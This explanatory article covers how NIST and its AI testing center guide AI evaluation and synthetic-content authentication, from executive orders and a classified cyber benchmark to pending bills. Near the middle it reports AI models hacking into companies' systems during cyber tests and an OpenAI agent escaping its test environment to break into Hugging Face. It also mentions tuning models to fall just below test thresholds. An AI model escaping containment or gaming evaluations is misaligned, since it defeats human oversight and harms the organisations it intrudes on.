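# How national standards agencies guide AI safety testing and content authentication

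## What a national standards agency does

A national standards agency is a government body that develops reliable ways of measuring things and helps industry and government agree on common technical specifications. In the United States, this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Much of its work is physical. NIST calibrates instruments, runs time services and sells reference materials, which are samples measured so carefully that other laboratories can check their own equipment against them. It also publishes guidance on how to test what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and how to establish where an image, a recording or a text came from. Most of this guidance is voluntary, which raises the questions of whether the methods measure what they are supposed to measure and why anyone would follow guidance that nobody enforces.

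Congress founded the agency in 1901. According to NIST (2009), American industry then had a second-rate measurement infrastructure that lagged behind those of the United Kingdom and Germany. The agency was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. IEEE's profile *NIST* links the new name to a wider mandate, which expanded the agency's work beyond calibration to include developing technology and transferring it to industry.

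A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and Congress has never given NIST a general power to regulate. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe medicine off the market, but NIST's job is to measure, compare standards and coordinate their use. It therefore cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or order a recall. It also has no control or oversight over other agencies' work on standards, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that coordinates voluntary standards. Computer security is a partial exception, since the Commerce Secretary can make some of NIST's security standards binding on federal agencies. NIST's lack of power may be useful, because a company has less to lose by showing a flawed product to a laboratory that cannot punish it.

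Measuring something is a different task from deciding how much of it is too much. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and regulation, separates the two in Circular A-119, its instructions to agencies on the use of standards. OMB (2016) leaves it to regulators to determine the acceptable level of risk, set the level of protection and weigh risk against cost. It also tells agencies that a mainly empirical standard for units or test methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny than one based on less objective factors. The separation is not complete, because someone has to choose what to measure.

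### From a measurement to a rule

A *measurement method* is a written procedure for producing a number, such as a test of how well a bicycle helmet protects its wearer. A technician straps the helmet to a metal head with a sensor inside, drops it from a fixed height onto a steel block, and records the peak deceleration. The procedure specifies the height, the block and the number of drops, so a second laboratory that follows it should get nearly the same number. The method does not specify which number is good enough. It may also miss an important kind of injury even when laboratories' results agree, because riders often hit the road at an angle, which twists the head, and a straight drop reveals little about twisting.

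*Guidance* is advice that a government agency publishes in its own name. For example, an agency might recommend that laboratories test helmets hot, cold and wet, add an angled drop, and report the worst result as well as the average. The agency may ask the public for comments, but it alone decides on the text, and a manufacturer who ignores the advice breaks no law.

A *voluntary consensus standard* is developed differently. Manufacturers, test laboratories, doctors and cyclists' groups sit on a standards organisation's committee, argue over drafts, and eventually agree that a helmet passes if the peak stays below a certain limit in a certain test. The pass mark then has the support of people who might otherwise have fought it. Compliance is optional, but a manufacturer may want the standard's name on the box because shops and insurers look for it.

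The last step is a *binding rule*, by which a legislature or regulator forbids the sale of helmets that fail. It can write out the requirements itself or cite the committee's standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Trade law calls such a document a "technical regulation", and OMB repeats the World Trade Organization's definition, under which compliance must be mandatory. A contract can also make a standard binding, but only on the supplier who signs it, as when a city includes the standard in its terms for buying helmets for its hire bicycles.

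These categories overlap in official usage. OMB says a standard may consist of test methods, definitions of terms or labelling requirements, among other things, so the drop procedure itself can become a standard once a committee adopts it. OMB excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct, so even a detailed ethical code published by an AI company would not qualify.

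### Who writes American standards

In the United States, private organisations rather than a national agency write most national standards. ANSI describes this arrangement as uniquely decentralised and led by the private sector. One of these organisations is ASTM International, a non-profit founded in 1898. Its standards are voluntary, but agencies often adopt them in regulations or purchasing. Around 2016, more than 1,400 people from federal agencies took part in its technical committees. Under OMB's policy, civil servants on such committees can debate, vote and serve as chair on an equal footing with other members, and their participation does not commit their agencies to the result.

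OMB does not accept every private group's document as a consensus standard. It asks for five things in the procedure:

- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and can see how the process works.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has a meaningful part, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and an impartial way of resolving them.
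- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

These five criteria cover how a committee worked. A committee could meet them all and still agree on a poor test, so OMB separately asks agencies to consider whether a standard is effective and suitable for their needs.

Congress turned the preference for such standards into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which took effect in March 1996. Section 12 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may use something else if compliance would be unlawful "or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send OMB an explanation. Congress also told agencies to consult these bodies and to join in their work where that serves the public interest.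 It gave NIST the job of coordinating public and private activity on standards and on conformity assessment, which means showing that a product meets its requirements through testing, inspection, certification or the supplier's own declaration.

Circular A-119 is older than the Act, and OMB later revised it to implement the Act. It discourages "government-unique" standards, which the government develops for its own use. An agency that chooses one over an available consensus standard must report the choice and its reasons to NIST by the end of December each year. NIST passes the reports on, and the Commerce Department has sent OMB a yearly summary since 1997, according to NIST (2023).

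The Circular lets an agency decline to use a standard it judges "impractical". OMB defines the term to include standards that are infeasible, inadequate, inefficient or merely less useful than another. The agency must explain its decision, but any reasonable explanation is enough. The policy applies only to executive branch agencies, so it affects a private company only when an agency puts a standard into a regulation or a contract.

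If a private body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, OMB also wants the agency to join that work, or at least follow it, rather than write a competing standard. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may use another kind, develop its own or ask a standards organisation to start one. The second case covers an agency that needs an AI test before any committee has finished its work, and NIST's guidance is an obvious place for that agency to look.

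OMB also prefers performance standards, which state the required result, to prescriptive ones, which state how to achieve it. For helmets, a performance standard limits the peak deceleration, while a prescriptive one fixes the thickness of the foam. For AI, this would mean favouring requirements on what a model does under test over requirements on how its developer trains it. Developers would be free to find better methods, but regulation would rely almost entirely on the test, and a flawed test would let a bad model through.

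NIST scientists contribute measurements and expertise to the private committees. NIST also chairs the committee where agencies discuss standards policy, collects the agencies' yearly reports, and issues guidance on conformity assessment.

### The AI side of NIST

NIST's AI publications repeatedly use the term TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. These activities produce evidence of what a system does and whether it suits its purpose. Testing produces results, and evaluation means judging them. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it does the job that people need done. A helmet that stays under the limit in the drop test has passed verification, but it may still fail validation if it doesn't protect riders in real crashes.

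The other is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. *Map* means establishing what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm. *Measure* means analysing and tracking those risks, which includes most TEVV. *Manage* means deciding which risks to act on and acting on them. A bank that wants a model to sort loan applications would make someone responsible for it, work out which applicants it might treat unfairly, test for that, and then fix the model, restrict it or drop it. The framework sets no pass mark, so the bank decides how much unfairness to tolerate within the limits of the law.

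Two parts of NIST do most of its work on AI. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is a permanent laboratory that deals with computing in general, from cybersecurity to the AI RMF. The other is a much younger center for testing advanced AI, which has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would stay within NIST and work with ITL's AI programs.

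The third name comes from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Officials have mostly complied, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on departments' websites.

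NIST's titles are mixed in the same way. Its overview page on AI now has the heading *Super intelligence*, while the AI RMF keeps its old name. In November 2026 the center asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*; "uplift" means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The center itself is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems, and gives it six duties:

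- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
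- to assess security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that come with the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control;
- to coordinate evaluations and the development of methods with other federal bodies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with NIST staff for US dominance of international standards.

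The list is almost word for word the one the Commerce Department issued in 2025, with SI in place of AI. The earlier version named ITL as the center's partner on standards, while the current one refers only to NIST staff. That could reflect a change in responsibilities or just tidier wording. The center's access to companies' models depends on agreements that the companies can refuse. The six duties don't cover the origin of images, recordings or text, so the center's remit includes only part of NIST's work on AI.

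NIST usually begins work on AI guidance when Congress, the president or the Commerce Department assigns it a task. Staff publish a draft and revise it in response to comments. NIST or outside laboratories test models and tools, which can show whether the recommended methods work. Federal agencies, their suppliers and other companies then decide whether to use the guidance.

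## Who gives the agency its AI tasks and how they have changed

Congress gives NIST some of its AI tasks by statute. The president assigns others by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch, and the Commerce Secretary can add more without a statute or an order. A statute lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it, but a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office. Since 2023, most of NIST's new AI work has come from presidents and secretaries, and its direction has changed when new ones took office.

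| Instrument | Task for NIST or its center | Deadline | Result | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Develop a voluntary risk management framework and update it | January 2023 | AI RMF, January 2023 | The statute and the framework |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Write guidance on generative AI, secure development and adversarial testing | 26 July 2024 | Two final documents and one draft in July 2024 | The documents; President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 |
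| Commerce Secretary's statement, June 2025 | Carry out six continuing duties at the center | None | Evaluations of Chinese models from September 2025 | The duties, under the center's new name |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Revise the AI RMF, help agencies test AI, evaluate American and Chinese models | None | The same evaluations cover part of the list | A policy document without legal force of its own |
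| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advise on a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary access framework | 1 August 2026 | Officials reported a final framework on 3 August | The order; the framework was still unpublished on 10 September |

### The 2020 statute and the 2023 order

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary AI risk management framework (the AI RMF) with industry and other outside groups. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, a few weeks late. The Act also authorised spending on NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

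President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was more specific. It gave NIST 270 days to extend the AI RMF to generative AI, adapt its advice on secure software development to AI models, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. On the day of the deadline, NIST released the final generative AI profile and software guidance, along with an initial public draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. A second draft followed in January 2025. The order also covered the labelling of synthetic content, and *Synthetic Content* (2023) lists NIST's assignments in that area.

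The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, the first version of the center, two days after President Biden signed the order.

One provision of the order would have given companies a strong reason to care about NIST's guidelines. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results, and it tied those tests to NIST's guidance. The department proposed a lasting reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed.

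### What a rescission takes away

President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Rescinding an order doesn't withdraw documents an agency has already published, so companies could keep using the generative AI profile. The rescission also didn't cancel NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which allowed the agency to receive "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The briefing notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every developer of the most capable models.

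NIST lost its instructions, so it no longer had to finish the draft on misuse, and other agencies no longer had to help it with shared tasks. The proposed reporting rule no longer had an order to carry out. NIST could continue any of the voluntary work under its general powers, but only if its new superiors wanted it to.

The center has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop noted in covering a bill that would provide one, so a Commerce Secretary can rename, redirect or close it. A statute could prevent that. It could also do things that a president largely cannot do alone, such as create penalties for companies that refuse to be tested or authorise money for several years. If a statute required the center to publish its findings, an official who ordered it to stop publishing would be breaking the law.

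Although the 2020 Act requires NIST to have a risk framework, it leaves most of the contents to the agency. An administration can therefore change what the framework covers without asking Congress, as one soon tried to do through the Action Plan.

### New instructions in 2025

In a June 2025 statement, Secretary Lutnick gave the center the six duties described earlier, without deadlines or a list of documents to produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce also said that the center would work with the department's other bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Those bureaus, as well as industry, might therefore use the center's findings on foreign models.

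The center produced some of what the Secretary asked for. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. A letter from the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) later cited both as examples of useful public work.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It recommended that NIST or the center should:

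- revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion;
- publish guidelines and resources to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes;
- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers;
- study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions;
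- consider turning an existing deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.

The plan set no dates for these tasks. It changed the emphasis more than the methods, because testing whether an American model can help with cyberattacks takes many of the same skills as testing a Chinese one. The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change as an apparent move from AI safety, such as encoding human values in a system, to AI security, such as protecting it from outside attack.

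### A classified benchmark under Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier he had declined to sign a very similar draft because of concerns about stifling innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The only substantive difference the firm found was that the signed order gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release, instead of 90.

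The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. Its third section sets up a way of assessing advanced models, and gives the work to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's agency for intercepting communications and protecting military and intelligence networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises operators of power grids, hospitals and the like. The full text appears with experts' comments in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The process has several steps:

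1. The three officials develop a classified benchmarking process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes this determination.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
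5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period therefore comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order also covers only models that a company plans to release. James Sanders of CNAS warned that this leaves out models used inside the company, for example in its own research, and might encourage developers to keep more models internal.

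NIST has a small part in this. The three officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, as they build the benchmark and the framework, but they can reject NIST's advice. The order also names the officials whom the NSA's director should consult about the determination, and NIST is not among them.

Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, called it a "mystery" that the center was not at least a co-lead, given its experience and capacity. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 statement put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations, which could use little of the secret information the NSA handles about software flaws and how to exploit them. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless expected the center to play a meaningful role, because so much of the government's technical expertise in testing AI models is there. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives the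 NSA no role in testing for biological or chemical risks, which remain among the center's duties.

Some critics worry about the NSA's combination of roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order does explicitly let the director set the threshold, but it doesn't say who settles a dispute over a particular model. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST write public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order leaves undefined.

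### How voluntary the framework is

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Formally, a developer can refuse to take part and still release its model. The Congressional Research Service listed three possible weaknesses: major developers might decline, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

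In practice the government had other means of pressure. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon, which had wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Then, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 while officials were still building the framework, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but the company would work with the government.

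These episodes suggest that companies' cooperation depended at least as much on what the White House might do next as on the terms of the order. NIST has no comparable leverage. By December the White House's SI Force had gone further, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

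On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the missing details included the metrics and how the government would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had also reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems.

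CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the center had a part in the testing or whether the government's cyber benchmark was any good.

### The halt on published assessments

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The center would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought that the order gave the center's existing work to a new group.

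The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that implementing the president's agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many contributing agencies.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. Budd supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the administration to let the center continue its work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He did not ask it to change the order or return the benchmark to NIST.

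The center published another assessment three weeks later, on 17 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. The center had completed the full 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July. The report covers cyber capabilities, so the halt can't have been a complete and lasting ban on publishing such findings.

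It is still unclear whether officials lifted the instruction, made an exception for foreign models or had meant the pause to be short. NIST released the assessment without mentioning the matter. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it developed through a partnership with the center to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in that field, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November NIST released the center's draft guidance on measuring uplift. Neither release settles the question, because both could be published while results for American models stay secret.

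### Secrecy and publication

Secrecy is useful in cyber testing. If foreign intelligence services could study the government's benchmark, they could work out which exploits it can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants this point before criticising the order. Published questions also get into training data, so a model may score well because it has seen the answers. A developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to land just below it.

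Published results can do harm too. A report that a model is good at breaking into a certain type of system helps criminals choose which model to use or steal, and it may appear before defenders have repaired anything. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which makes early reports more dangerous than before. The Journal linked the halt to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Budd wanted publication, but he also warned that adversaries might steal American technology or attack it with malicious prompts and corrupted training data. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to hand over their models, and the order promises to protect their intellectual property.

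One argument for publishing the tests is that a test is easier to trust when other laboratories can repeat it and look for mistakes, and few people can do that with a classified one. Hickok adds that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Researchers and smaller companies cannot know how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Regulators of medicines and vehicles, by contrast, use published criteria and keep records that courts or outside experts can eventually review.

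Published results also help defenders and buyers. Hickok expects even many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure will not learn how the models scored. Budd argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products and gave other researchers findings to build on. Remler made a commercial argument, that putting an intelligence agency at the center of the process might send the wrong message to allies interested in American technology. Hickok doubted that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems.

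Agencies could avoid much of this conflict by treating test questions and results differently. Sanders observed that evaluators often keep benchmark questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. There is a strong security case for withholding the questions, details of working attacks, and results that would expose unrepaired flaws. The case for a general halt on reports is weaker. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2, for example, and try it for themselves. But for an unreleased American model, it seems reasonable to delay a report until defenders have had time to act. An indefinite delay would be harder to justify, because the public would never learn whether the test had been sound.

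### Money and people

The center has had little money for this range of duties. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the new AI Safety Institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment.

In June 2026 a congressional discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposed authorising $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That is ten times the 2024 figure, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

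The agencies that received the new tasks in 2026 also had money problems, and work moved away from NIST did not always go to an agency with more staff to spare. Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would fund some of the work or who would supply the technical resources for the benchmark. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to Michelle Nie of CNAS, and the president's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting its funding by a further $707 million.

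### The bills before Congress

The June discussion draft would have given the center a statutory basis by formally establishing it within the Commerce Department, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The center would still have written voluntary guidelines, evaluated systems and monitored progress. In the same month, the House Science Committee (2026) had a bill that would allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center to another agency in the department or make it a separate agency.

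Even this was more than the White House had wanted in March 2026, when it told Congress in a policy framework to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By 4 December, three more ambitious proposals were under consideration. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how much the government can demand, and these differences would largely determine what remains for NIST to do.

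Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to check developers' work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That version created an Under Secretary of Commerce to run the system and, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out, did not mention the center. Trahan has since revised the bill. If the revised version keeps this arrangement, the center would stay in NIST without a statutory basis, and a second office in the same department would oversee frontier AI. The verification organisations would still need sound test methods, and NIST would be a natural source of them.

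Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also use independent verification organisations, so NIST could again supply methods and leave the testing to others. Those methods would matter far more than they do now, because a badly designed test could block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

The SAFE AI Act would change the center most. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also include civil penalties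 and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The center could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

The center would then be a regulator, and Congress would have to decide whether a regulator belongs in NIST. Keeping it there would put test methods and enforcement powers in one agency, and companies might become more guarded with NIST's scientists. If Congress moved it out, NIST would keep the AI RMF, its work on content authentication and its support for standards committees, but lose the staff who know most about testing frontier models.

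None of this is likely to happen soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unpassed bills lapse then, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress that Democrats control.

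## How a guidance document is drafted, reviewed and turned into a standard

NIST staff usually ask outsiders for information before they start writing for an AI task. They can publish a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may respond. In December 2023 NIST did this for several of its tasks under Order 14110. One was a report on synthetic content, which means images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, staff planned to base the draft on the responses and the work of a public working group on generative AI.

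Staff may also hold a workshop. At one on 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed how to handle AI incidents, such as an attack on a model or harm from a malfunction. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the event. The report collects the participants' views and lists future work, including an update of NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. It prepares for new guidance, which NIST still has to write.

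NIST next puts an initial public draft online with a list of questions for readers. In 2026 it has often allowed about two months for comments. It set a 60-day period for the center's draft on automated tests of language models, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and for NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own needs. But on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against AI systems with a deadline of 18 December, which gives readers 39 days.

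NIST's policy on publishing comments varies. In 2024 people could file comments on synthetic content through regulations.gov, the government's public comment website. For the 2026 benchmark draft, the center asked for emails and said it "does not plan to publish this feedback", although it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. For the TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST said it "may release comments" and that staff might use AI to summarise them. Keeping comments private could encourage companies to describe problems with their tests. But companies have no promise of confidentiality, and the public has no easy way to see who asked for what.

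NIST staff then decide what to change. Sometimes they share their plans before the next draft. For an online session on 28 April 2026 about a guide to AI and cybersecurity, NIST (2026) circulated a paper covering two topics from earlier feedback, with proposed ways to address them. Participants could object while the text could still be changed.

After revising a draft, NIST either publishes another draft or approves a final text, which anyone can download for free. It may also abandon the work if no law or order requires it to finish. Final documents can go out of date, so NIST issues new editions of some. The November draft on attacks, which has 2026 in its number, includes a new index of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

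### The synthetic content report, from draft to final

NIST released the draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), numbered AI 100-4, on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The document surveys ways to record where content came from and to detect AI-generated material.

Three nonprofits sent detailed requests. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil liberties online, praised the draft but wanted more on cooperation and research (*Comment on NIST AI 100-4*, 2024). The Partnership on AI, whose partners include companies, universities, media and civil society groups, asked for clearer terms and more on metadata. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as when and where a photograph was taken. A digital signature on metadata shows who vouched for it and whether anyone has changed it since. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) focused on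 personal data and on coordination within the government.

The table compares some of their requests with the main text of the two versions.

| Commenter | Request | April draft | November final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | A separate, fuller section on signed metadata | A short section on authentication and a paragraph on security | Longer sections on signatures and their weaknesses, such as stolen keys |
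| Partnership on AI | Consistent use of "direct disclosure" (labels people see) and "indirect disclosure" (data machines read) | Both terms explained early on | Both terms explained in a new section on labels, but only as names sometimes used |
| Partnership on AI | Discussion of how to show that someone online is human | None | None |
| CDT | Discussion of StopNCII and Take It Down, which help stop the spread of intimate images | Neither named | StopNCII named as an example |
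| CDT | Warning messages for people who try to generate abusive images | None | A short passage on such messages |
| CDT | A call for companies to give independent researchers data | Calls for research, without saying who should supply data | No such call, but general advice on sharing datasets and code |
| Future of Privacy Forum | More attention to privacy, including personal data in watermarks | Privacy discussed mainly for metadata | A new section on privacy and watermarks |
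| Future of Privacy Forum | Coordination with other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission on impersonation | None | None |

The final text moved towards several of the technical requests. It's harder to show that the letters caused the changes, because others may have made the same points and NIST's own staff may have seen the gaps. NIST did not list which comments it accepted or rejected. Its statement that the report "reflects public feedback" isn't evidence of the letters' influence, because the same sentence was already in the April draft, before anyone could have commented on it.

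At least one change went against a commenter's request. The Partnership on AI wanted more detail in a table of metadata types, but NIST removed the table from the main text.

Requests that went beyond technical methods had less visible effect. CDT wanted NIST to propose a continuing process in which developers, social media companies, researchers and users would work out how to label content across platforms. Both versions of the report contain a general call for coordination, in much the same words, but neither includes such a process. NIST may have avoided recommendations that would make demands on companies, or the requests may have fallen outside the report's scope, which was limited to technical approaches and generally excluded regulatory and market-based ones. The limited scope seems enough to explain the omission, though the two explanations are hard to separate for an agency that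 doesn't regulate.

NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final text on 18 November 2024, almost 11 months after the request for information. Staff had spent about four months producing the draft and five and a half months revising it after comments closed. The comment period took 34 days, about a tenth of the total, so shortening it would not have made the report appear much sooner.

### The consortium

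NIST also has a standing group of outside organisations, which it announced as the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. The group began work in January 2024. Membership grew from about 200 to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments, MeriTalk reported.

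On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping the word "safety", as The National (2026) noted. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and the use of American AI. It set up six task groups:

- AI TEVV Zero Draft: prepares material for a standard on TEVV.
- Annotation for AI Risks & Validity: helps develop tools for NIST's ARIA program, which assesses the risks and effects of AI.
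- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods: identifies the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL): works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.
- AI Documentation Cards: writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
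- Chemical and Biological Security: restarts an earlier group that shares ways of measuring AI's effects in those fields.

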